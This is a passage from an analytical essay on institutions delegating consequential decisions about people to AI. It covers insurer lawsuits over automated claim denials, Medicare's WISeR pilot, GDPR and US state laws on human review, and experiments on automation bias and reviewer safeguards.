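| Better program | 5% | −$220 | −$120 |

An insurer that considered only this money would adopt the worse program and reject the better one. Greater accuracy would then lead to less delegation, contrary to premise 1.

Real insurers have reasons to avoid wrongful refusals, including lawsuits, regulators and members who leave. The example also doesn't show how UnitedHealth makes its decisions, and the company denies that it saves money in this way. But it does show how much the appeal rate matters. If every patient appealed and still won 80% of the time, the insurer would gain nothing, because it would keep $1,000 and spend $1,000 on appeals. Appeals make wrongful refusals less profitable, which protects some patients who don't appeal.

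### Humana and Cigna

In December 2023, Joanne Barrows and Susan Hagood sued a second insurer, Humana, over the same program. They allege in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that Humana used nH Predict to override patients' own doctors despite knowing the predictions were highly inaccurate. They also repeat the 0.2% appeal rate, so they need better evidence for it too.

If the allegations in both cases are right, a patient who left UnitedHealth to avoid nH Predict could have been assessed by it again at Humana. UnitedHealth confirms that naviHealth reviews care for other companies' Medicare Advantage plans. A choice of insurers does little to make consent voluntary if they all buy their reviews from the same company.

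Cigna members are suing over a system called PxDx, which they say let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second (HEALTH CARE un-covered). On 30 October 2026, they asked a federal court in California to let the case proceed on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

According to this allegation, a doctor officially made every decision, but a second is too short to open a patient's file. If the figure is right, Cigna's doctors had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority over the claims, while the system had most of the real authority.

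Speed alone doesn't prove the review was inadequate. If a plan plainly excludes a certain test, a doctor could refuse a thousand claims for it at once without being careless. The doctor would need to read each file only if the answer depended on the patient's condition. A court could learn more from the types of claim in each batch than from the average time per claim.

### Medicare's own pilot

Older Americans who don't want an insurer reviewing their care can choose traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorisation. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, traditional Medicare made fewer than 400,000 of these reviews in 2023, or roughly one for every hundred people it covered, while Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million, almost two per member.

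The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, is now testing more of these reviews in the traditional programme. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq describes the agency's pilot, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), which began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to last six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that CMS considers especially prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and implants that stimulate nerves.

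CMS states that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, but this statement doesn't cover how long they spend on a case, how often they disagree with the AI, or whether anyone questions them when they do.

A patient in one of the six states could avoid the pilot by joining a Medicare Advantage plan, but 99% of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require prior authorisation for some services. Many of those insurers probably use AI as well, since 84% of insurers in one survey said they used it for tasks such as managing care, approving requests and detecting fraud. Switching is therefore unlikely to help someone who objects to AI having any part in these decisions.

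WISeR also differs from the delegation that premise 2 describes. CMS had previously required advance review for only a limited range of services, so many of these treatments had no human reviewer for AI to replace. The agency has added a decision, and AI probably helped by making each review cheaper. If other institutions do the same, AI could influence many more decisions about other people without any official handing over a decision she used to make.

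The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked CMS in January for records about WISeR's design, safeguards, vendors and performance. The EFF says CMS didn't answer, and it sued for the records on 25 March. It is not asking the court to stop the pilot.

EFF alleges that reviewers in Texas have approved a far smaller share of requests than Medicare Advantage plans, which approve roughly 92%. This is weak evidence of wrongful refusals, because CMS chose to review treatments it suspected were wasteful. Even a perfect reviewer would probably approve fewer of these than of medical requests in general.

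EFF's more troubling claim is that the technology companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from refused care. At that rate, refusing a $10,000 implant could earn a company $2,000, whether or not the patient needed it. The clinicians' review is the main protection against this incentive, and it works much better if their own pay and job security don't depend on savings.

WISeR comes closer than nH Predict to the democratic authorisation that Stone and Mittelstadt favour, because a public agency announced it in advance and stated who would make the refusals. But Estlund requires that the public be able to recognise its accuracy, which they can't do without records of how it performs. Those records would need to include the refusal rate, how many refusals clinicians overturned, and how many in a random sample of refusals were wrong.

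### How often accuracy was the reason

None of these four cases offers good evidence that an institution handed over decisions because its software had become more accurate. The plaintiffs in *Lokken* say UnitedHealth wanted to save money. UnitedHealth denies that it delegated refusals. It does defend reviews of this kind in general, saying they control costs and reduce unnecessary care, as Congress intended. The Humana plaintiffs say the company knew the program's predictions were poor and used it anyway.

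WISeR is the case where accuracy most clearly matters. CMS wants to control spending, reduce care that lacks clinical support, and improve patients' outcomes, and it can do the last two only if the reviews are usually right. The records EFF has requested could help show whether they are, and might also show whether CMS had evidence of the systems' accuracy before the pilot began.

These cases therefore give only modest support to the rival explanation that cost drives delegation. They come from one industry in one country, and two of the four rest on little more than the plaintiffs' allegations. Lawsuits are also a biased sample, because a hospital that adopts excellent software after a careful trial, and treats its patients better as a result, is unlikely to be sued.

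Accuracy could matter more later. Suppose an independent audit found that nH Predict estimated patients' needs better than medical directors did. UnitedHealth could then offer a cheaper plan whose contract said the program would decide, and many members might accept it. Those members could not use a claim like the one in *Lokken*, which depends on a promise that doctors would decide. They would have to rely on outside rules, such as a 2024 federal rule against using AI as the sole basis for refusing coverage and similar laws in several states.

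## Legal safeguards: notice, refusal and human review

A rule that bars insurers from denying coverage based solely on an AI system's output protects patients regardless of what their contracts allow, even if they have never heard of the rule. Many other laws give people the right to learn that AI played a part in a decision, to refuse its use, or to ask for an explanation, a human decision or an appeal. These rights help only people who know about them and have the time to use them.

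### The main laws

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The newer AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, to make it possible for people to oversee them. Organisations that use these systems must assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The EU has since postponed these duties in amendments adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

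In the US, most of the new rules come from the states. Colorado repealed its AI Act on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

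California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is narrower still, covering firing and discipline. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

Apart from Article 22, none of these duties applies yet, so nobody can say how well they work. The American ones may not last. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes Colorado's AI legislation as a prime target of the Trump administration's attempts to override state rules. The health policy organisation KFF notes in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that Congress is also considering AI legislation.

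### Learning that AI played a part

Someone who doesn't know that software helped to reject her can't use any of her other rights. An employer, landlord or benefits office in Colorado will have to tell people before it uses AI to influence a decision about them. A prominent public notice is enough, such as a link near where the person applies. Many applicants will probably scroll past it, as they do with privacy policies.

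The second notice is more useful because it arrives when she has a reason to read it. If the decision goes against her, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the part AI played in it, and to explain her rights. This may be too late for a tenant or a shop worker, since someone else could have the flat or the job by then.

California's law requires the notice sooner. An employer that relied mainly on AI to fire or discipline a worker must tell the worker so when it announces the decision, in a separate document and in the language it normally uses with its staff. The law doesn't require any warning before the decision or any notice to job applicants.

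An earlier, broader bill covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, and generally required notice before an employer used the software, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed it in 2025. HR Dive reports that he objected to imposing "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He had a point, because people stop reading notices that come with everything. But the narrower law leaves out the supermarket applicant, who has less bargaining power than an employee and is less likely to find out about the software on her own.

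Patients have the least protection in Colorado. Most of the state's law doesn't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including hospitals and health insurers. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they may include with their other notices about patients' rights. A patient in Gene Lokken's position would learn that his insurer used such technology, but not that it had used it in his case. Insurers that already comply with a separate Colorado law on algorithms also count as complying with this one. EPIC objects that many of the organisations most likely to use these systems are exempt.

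### Refusing an automated decision

Article 22 is formally stronger than a right to refuse. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions. An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

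Only the last of these involves asking her. An online lender that decides every loan in seconds, with no staff to read applications, may argue that it can't offer its loans any other way. Its customer has agreed to borrow money, but not to let software decide her application. A benefits office might rely on an act of parliament, which is much closer to the democratic authorisation that Stone and Mittelstadt favour than to consent.

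If the lender relies on explicit consent, the customer lifts the ban by ticking a box. This gives the lender permission but does little to protect her, especially if every other lender asks for the same consent. The GDPR partly addresses this problem. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still have a human intervene, give her side of the story and contest the decision, even if her consent was a formality.

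The European Commission wants to relax Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would make clear that an organisation that meets the conditions can automate a decision even if a person could have made it. A lender, for example, could no longer be told to hire someone to make a decision just because it was able to. Some businesses welcome this as a clarification, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change matters most where a person could make the decision but would be slower or more expensive, which is true of nearly every decision in the argument about better AI.

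National governments seem less keen on the change. A draft compromise in the Council of the EU, where they negotiate, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It will start talks once the European Parliament has also agreed a position, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* in The Brussels Times. Article 22 could still change.

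Neither Colorado's law nor SB 947 lets anyone refuse AI in advance, although SB 947 leaves in place whatever rules California's privacy agency makes on automated decisions. SB 947 instead bans employers from relying solely on AI when they fire or discipline someone. A ban suits an employee who can't risk annoying her employer by objecting, but it is less welcome to one who distrusts her manager and would rather be judged on sales figures.

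An individual worker can't waive the law, but her union can do so through a collective agreement if the agreement waives it explicitly and contains its own protection against management by algorithm. This is more convincing consent than a worker ticking a box on a form, because a union can usually demand something in return and can't be fired for refusing. However, the agreement also binds members who voted against it.

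### Getting an explanation

The AI Act will entitle people affected by many high-risk systems to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Colorado's law gives people less, requiring the organisation to provide, on request, the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The organisation can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so.

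Suppose software marks down a prospective tenant because of a two-year gap in her rental history, when she was living with her sister, and the landlord rejects her application. Under these provisions she can learn that the software used rental records and where they came from, but the landlord doesn't have to tell her that the gap was the reason for the rejection. A human reviewer must be able to see the principal factors behind the software's output, but the law doesn't require the reviewer to share them with her.

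She can also correct factual mistakes in her data. Correcting a record that wrongly shows three years without a home instead of two may help a little. But the legal right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the dates are accurate but the software's conclusion from them is silly, she needs someone to reconsider the decision.

An employee in California has a similar problem. She can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used, but that isn't the same as the reason it recommended firing her. Under both laws, people learn what went into the software but much less about why it produced its answer. They can then spot a wrong address or a mix-up between two people with the same name. But as AI systems improve, a larger share of the remaining disputes will probably be about judgement, and a list of inputs is little help with those.

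### A human decision

Colorado's law defines "meaningful human review" in unusual detail. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, such as the claimant's letters, and not default to the system's output. She must also know what the organisation uses the output for, its limitations, what kinds of data went into it and which factors mattered most.

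This is a good description of what a rubber stamp lacks. Its one large omission is that it sets no limit on how many cases a reviewer handles and no minimum time for each. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a time limit made people much worse at overcoming a chatbot's wrong answers, so a trained reviewer with full authority could still fail if her office gave her 200 cases a day.

The right also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law doesn't define the phrase. This is where better AI could weaken it. Suppose a review costs an employer $60, and the reviewer spots every wrong rejection she sees:

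| Share of reviewed rejections that are wrong | Cost of correcting one wrong rejection |
|---|---|
| 10% | $600 |
| 2% | $3,000 |
| 0.5% | $12,000 |

As the software improves, the employer will at some point say that review no longer makes commercial sense. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects will lose as much as she would have under the older, less accurate system, and she will be less likely to have a person review her case. The attorney general has to adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, and could prevent this by requiring that the cost of review be judged against what the person stands to lose.

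California's standard is easier to meet. An employer that relies mainly on AI to fire or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the AI's output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer may use personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but may also use the same data that produced the output. An earlier version of the bill would have required an independent investigation.

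A warehouse system might recommend firing a packer because he scans too few parcels. The reviewer opens the scanning records, sees the same low count and confirms the decision. She has checked only that the software counted correctly, and hasn't learned that his scanner was broken for most of March, which his supervisor could have told her. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's reading of the same image as an independent second opinion. A rule requiring reviewers to consult at least one source the software had not used would help.

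California has sought to protect patients by protecting the role of the professionals who treat them. Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS reports in *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), the new health laws ensure that doctors can use their own judgement when AI tools play a part in care.

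A doctor's right to disagree with the AI can benefit patients even if they haven't consented, complained or learned that the software is being used. But the right is most useful to a doctor who wants to disagree. If she has come to accept whatever the AI recommends, she still has her formal authority, so the law has nothing to correct.

### When a person only signs

In most of the delegation this argument describes, a person still officially makes the decision, so a law that covers only fully automated decisions could miss most of it. The three laws that protect individuals most directly differ in how far they cover decisions that involve a person.

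| Law | Which decisions it covers | If an official signs whatever the software recommends |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those based "solely" on automated processing | Depends on whether the signature counts as human involvement |
| Colorado's new law | Those that AI "materially influences" | Covered |
| California's SB 947 | Firing and discipline based "solely" or "primarily" on AI | Covered |

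An official who earns $30 an hour and signs a case every 20 seconds costs about 17 cents a case. If that signature were enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, almost any organisation could afford to avoid the article. The person affected would then be worse off than if no official had been involved, because she would lose her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. A court or regulator can prevent this by asking whether the official actually considered the case, but it needs evidence of how the official worked, which belongs to the organisation.

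Colorado's test avoids most of the difficulty. It covers a decision, even one signed by an official, if the AI's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or recommending what to do. An organisation might still argue that its staff would have reached the same decision without the software. The law lets the attorney general address this argument with presumptions and objective indicators. He could, say, presume influence wherever staff follow the software in 98% of cases, and require the organisation to prove that its staff reached their own view each time.

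SB 947 similarly puts the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that an employer used AI in a decision to discipline or fire a worker, the employer has to show either that it didn't rely mainly on the AI or that it followed the rules. This is one of the more valuable parts of the law, because an employee could hardly prove how much her manager relied on the AI.

Broad tests also have gaps. Colorado exempts tools that a person uses only to summarise or organise information for human review, but a summary can determine the outcome of a case without recommending one. If it mentions a claimant's three missed appointments but omits the letter explaining them, the caseworker will probably refuse the claim and believe that she decided it herself.

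The law also exempts chatbots that give consumers information, provided that nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A caseworker who pastes a claim into a general chatbot without telling her employer does intend to use it for such a decision, so the exemption probably wouldn't cover her. But her employer can't notify the claimant if it doesn't know she is using the chatbot.

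Whether a decision is "solely" automated is a poor test of how serious it is. A fully automated renewal of a parking permit matters much less than a prison sentence that a judge copies from a score. There is still a reasonable case for keeping the stricter duties for fully automated decisions, because applying them to every spreadsheet would annoy people without protecting anyone. Newsom complained of overly broad restrictions when he vetoed the 2025 bill. Colorado's legislators seem to have worried about this too, since their list of exclusions includes calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters.

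### Whether human review protects anyone

All these laws rest on the assumption that a person can catch the software's mistakes, and American courts have tended to share it. Solove and Matsumi call this the Better Together Argument, the claim that people and machines together decide better than people alone. They cite a 2010 Indiana Supreme Court ruling that assessment tools help sentencing judges weigh the factors the law requires them to consider. They reply that people often review algorithmic output badly, and say they have yet to see "a workable blueprint" for combining people and machines.

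Ben Green, with Chen, ran the experiment in which people added racial bias to an algorithm's risk estimates. In 2022, Green argued that people mostly can't do what laws on human oversight of government algorithms expect of them. He thinks these laws also do harm, because they make a bad system easier to adopt. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks every decision, and it can blame the same official when something goes wrong.

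California's law could have this effect. The letter to an employee fired mainly on an AI system's recommendation must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. This statement is the same whether the reviewer spent a week interviewing her colleagues or four minutes looking at the scanning records, and it will probably make her less inclined to complain.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that there is evidence people can do the kind of oversight the agency proposes. The public would then have to approve. This fits the evidence better than simply requiring a reviewer. An employer that tested its recruiters first, as Dell'Acqua did, would have learned that they made a good system less accurate by overriding it at the wrong times. The AI Act requires organisations to choose competent overseers and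 support them, but not to show that those overseers catch errors.

Green's criticism applies much more strongly to routine checks than to requested reviews. An official who signs 1,000 decisions a day is looking for a few mistakes among many correct answers without knowing where they are. When the prospective tenant asks for a review, she tells the reviewer where to look and supplies the fact the software lacked, that she was living with her sister. The economic models predict that people will check less when errors are rare, but errors should be more common among disputed cases.

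Reviews on request reach few people. If an office wrongly refuses 500 claims a year, an official who glances at every refusal and catches one error in five would correct 100 of them. If the office instead offers a thorough review on request, and 12% of the wrongly refused claimants ask for one, a reviewer who catches four errors in five would correct only 48. The thorough review would correct more errors if more than a quarter of those claimants used it. So a law that relies on requests needs to make them very easy, or it will protect fewer people than a quick check of every refusal would.

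Even a weak routine check has some value. The one in this example misses 400 wrong decisions, but it corrects 100 that would stand if it were abolished. Green's remedy also does not help someone who has already received a wrong decision. Even if an agency convinces the public that its system is right 99% of the time, her case may be in the other 1%. She needs the right to a review, and the agency should also have to show that its reviews change wrong decisions.

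### Appeals and enforcement

Little is known about how often people use rights like these. The 12% in the example is roughly the share of refused requests that Medicare Advantage patients appealed in 2023, and those patients had doctors who wanted the treatment approved. A rejected job applicant has no such advocate and may never learn whether she was the better candidate, so she seems less likely to ask for a review.

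If someone in Colorado asks for a human review, the organisation that rejected her picks the reviewer. The law creates no independent tribunal and gives her no new right to sue. Her existing rights remain, so a benefit claimant can still use the ordinary appeals against a public agency, and someone who has suffered discrimination can still go to court. The use of AI is no defence to a discrimination claim. The law also voids contract terms in which a developer and its customer sign away their own liability for discrimination.

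That protection is limited. If a company uses a screening system that treats every group alike, but doesn't tell anyone or offer a review, nobody has a discrimination claim. The company has broken the rules on notice and review, but only the attorney general can enforce them.

He won't have much help, since the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would need four-tenths of one employee. Until 2030 he must also generally give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before he brings a case, unless the violation was knowing or repeated or can't be fixed. An organisation that breaks the rules on purpose therefore risks a penalty without a warning, but only if someone discovers the violation.

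In California, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check costs an employer $150 in a manager's time, on these figures alone the check saves money only if the chance of a penalty for skipping it is above 30%, and few employers face odds that high. The commissioner and prosecutors can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, which gives them more reason to pursue a large employer that skips the check for hundreds of people than a small one that skips it once.

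Colorado's attorney general will report every year from January 2028 on the cases the office has brought and the warnings it has given. The report doesn't have to include how many people requested a human review or how many of them got a different decision. But organisations must keep compliance records for three years, and the attorney general has wide powers to make rules, so the office could probably require organisations to record those numbers.

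## Safeguards in the design of AI systems and of the reviewer's job

A law can require a trained reviewer with the power to change a decision, but how many errors she catches depends heavily on what her screen shows, what her employer pays her for and how much time she has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which an employer can change.

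### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who can accept the AI's answer or work out the case herself. Let *P*ᴬ be the AI's chance of being right and *P*ᴴ her own. A right decision earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working out the case costs her effort λ. She does best to accept the AI's answer when

*P*ᴬ ≥ *P*ᴴ − λ/(γ + β).

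If being right instead of wrong is worth £10 to her and the effort costs her £1, she accepts an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than she is. A bonus θ for every case that she works out herself and gets right changes the condition to

*P*ᴬ ≥ *P*ᴴ + (θ*P*ᴴ − λ)/(γ + β).

Setting the bonus θ to λ/*P*ᴴ makes the last term zero, so she accepts the AI's answer only when it is at least as likely to be right as her own. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, that bonus is £1.25. A larger bonus would give her an incentive to reject some AI answers that are more likely to be right than hers.

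Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or choose from 16 categories themselves. Maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
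| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 3p, plus 6p if solved alone |
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept the AI's answer less often, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations, and distinguishing a difference that small from chance ordinarily takes about a thousand people per group. Their method of weighting participants may have made the sample seem larger than it was. The gain was bigger, from 50% to 57%, on images that people usually classify better than the AI, which is where the bonus was meant to work.

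The targeted bonus also slowed people down. People offered it gave about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes (accuracy multiplied by images completed), compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus. An office with a fixed number of staff might therefore make fewer correct decisions with the bonus.

Some participants chose to solve an image alone and then entered the AI's answer. The rate was 45% when every image carried a bonus and 17% when none did. Part of the increase is probably innocent, since people who solve more images themselves will more often reach the AI's answer on their own, but several participants admitted copying for the money. A bonus for independent work avoids the contracting paradox because it doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes, but the office has to know the right answer and be able to tell independent work from copying.

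### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

It is harder for a reviewer to copy the AI's answer if the software hides it until she has recorded her own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other "cognitive forcing functions", which are measures meant to make people think. The other two were a 30-second wait and a button that people had to press to see the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, helped by a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

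When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With a forcing function, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People without AI were right about the same meals 49% of the time, so forcing functions recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that judging the meal before seeing the suggestion works better than waiting for it.

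Across all meals, forcing functions made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, forcing must have lowered accuracy by roughly 5 points on the rest. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes forcing functions as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. If a forcing function gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, it lowers overall accuracy once the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. These effects may well change with a better AI, but a manager who looks only at overall accuracy will probably find this safeguard harder to justify as the AI improves.

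*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to official decisions, based on RisCanvi, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending among prisoners in Catalonia. Officials see the program's assessment first and then confirm or modify it, and they reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

In the experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. The people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% of them were right at that step, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step.

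So asking for a judgment first may achieve little if the reviewer can quietly abandon it. An office could lock the reviewer's first answer and send the case to a colleague whenever it differs from the AI's. This would cost more, but the office would have a record of every disagreement. However, when the AI was right, judging first reduced the share of people who got both of those cases right from 63% to 35%. Many disagreements would therefore be the reviewer's mistake.

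Other attempts to make people think for themselves have had mixed results. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants gave their own answer and then read the AI's argument for its answer over theirs. They over-relied on the AI about as much as people who got ordinary explanations, perhaps because an argument aimed at their own choice was more persuasive. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that making people write their own response first did not help. People found it tiring and relied on the AI more once they no longer had to do it. The study recommends using such forcing functions only when the AI isn't confident. For a benefits office, a better rule might be to use them for every proposed refusal, since a mistake harms the claimant just as much when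 the AI is confident.

### Sending uncertain cases back to a person

An AI system can decline to answer and leave the case to a person, instead of hiding its answer temporarily. Developers usually test this by combining the AI's answers with decisions people made without AI. This assumes that people handle returned cases as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

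The clinicians read the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of these. The AI gave a separate prediction for each condition, and in one group the software replaced its wrong predictions with "the model defers to you". These are the results for the conditions where the AI was wrong or deferred:

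| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI deferred to the clinicians, unneeded treatment returned to its normal level, but missed treatment stayed as high as it was with wrong advice. The clinicians had confirmed that they understood the message, yet some may have taken the AI's silence about pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it. They may also have focused more on the conditions that the AI did mention. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used similar tools before and by 13 points among the others, so training might help. But the experienced clinicians also differed in age and profession, and Jabbour and colleagues call this comparison exploratory.

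A benefits system might have a similar effect if it answered four questions about a claim and left the fifth blank, because officials might read the blank as "not entitled". It may be safer for the system to return the whole claim without answering any of the questions.

The experiment also gave deferral an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong and hid all of them. A real system has to use its own uncertainty to choose which cases to defer. Suppose it makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims and sends an official the 200 claims with the least certain predictions, which include 35 of the errors. A careful official who corrects four in five of those errors fixes 28. The other 15 errors are among the 800 claims that the software decides alone. Deferral makes good use of an official's time, but she exercises judgment only in the cases that the software selects.

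### Assistants that hand the decision back

None of these designs affects an official who pastes a claim into a general chatbot. The chatbot's response then depends partly on how its developer has trained it to respond when someone asks it to decide. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six kinds of behaviour they consider to support human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape her future through her actions.

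For one of these, the researchers used 500 invented messages in which a user asks the model to make an important life decision and promises to act on its answer. Each message gives a reason the model should decide, such as the user's stress. OpenAI's model o3 marked the replies against a list of faults. Scores averaged 39%, ranging from 60% for Anthropic's models to 18% for xAI's. A typical reply expressed hesitation but recommended a course of action.

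Scores varied widely even within one company. OpenAI's o3 scored 49% and its GPT-4.1 scored 4%, so training seems to matter a lot. Scores can also fall from one generation of models to the next. On another test, of whether a model declines to act as a user's partner or adviser, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% and Claude 4 models 12–24%. Since users give disempowering conversations higher ratings, a developer that trains on those ratings has little commercial reason to improve. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are better evidence that developers can control this behaviour than of how current models behave.

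The scoring is also debatable. When 468 people assessed a sample of the replies, o3's scores agreed only moderately with their average, though better than individual people's scores did. Someone who has thought about a job offer for months may reasonably want a straight answer. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers shouldn't treat the scores as targets.

This test's main limitation for decisions about other people is that it concerns users' own lives. A chatbot that tells an official the decision is hers to make protects the official's judgment but does nothing to secure the claimant's consent. Asking the official a question such as "Did the claimant explain the missed appointments?" would help the claimant more. Models scored only 24% on asking clarifying questions, but four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%.

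### Limits on an agent's authority

When AI agents act on their own, an office can limit what they are able to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that anyone dealing with an agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for the action. People could grant this permission much as they already let a calendar app read their appointments.

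The permission can be a digital credential that carries its own limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that cryptography can prevent an agent that delegates work to another agent from granting it wider permissions than its own. Google's protocol for payments by agents uses mandates that the user signs for a particular transaction, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). The paper proposes checking an agent against the same record of authority that governs an organisation's human staff, with limits on each transaction and on the total.

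A benefits office could use such a system to let an agent request documents and approve claims, but never refuse a claim or pay less than the claimant asked for. An official would have to make every adverse decision under her own credential, and the office could withdraw the agent's authority at any time. This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction in a prompt, because the payment system would reject an unauthorized action whatever the agent concluded. However, the safeguard can't detect whether the official has read the file before she signs.

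The credential proves that the office authorised the agent, but not that the claimant agreed, and only the office can revoke it. The office could make its systems check whether she has refused and, if so, block every agent from opening her file. The technology does not require this, so it is a matter of policy.

### Agreement through a union

A union can bargain over AI for its members, as California's law on firing allows, and in many European workplaces employees elect a works council to represent them. Both can ask for the vendor's error rates and hire an expert to assess them, but they don't usually represent job applicants, who need the protection more.

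The officials who review benefit claims may have a union, though claimants do not. A union agreement could cap the number of cases an official handles in a day and forbid managers from disciplining officials for overruling the software. The plaintiffs in *Lokken* allege that naviHealth disciplined staff for doing so. Claimants would benefit from both terms, but officials have different interests and might accept a higher caseload in return for better pay. An elected panel of claimants with the power to reject a system would represent claimants more directly, although its decisions would still bind those who disagreed.

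### Testing reviewers with known errors

Suppose a benefits office says that a human reviews every decision. To test how well its reviewers catch AI errors, it plants 50 known errors in 1,000 files, as in Yin and colleagues' sentinel auditing. The reviewers catch 20, a detection rate of 40%. With only 50 planted errors, that estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 28% to 54%. If they caught 80 out of 200, the interval would run from about 33% to 47%.

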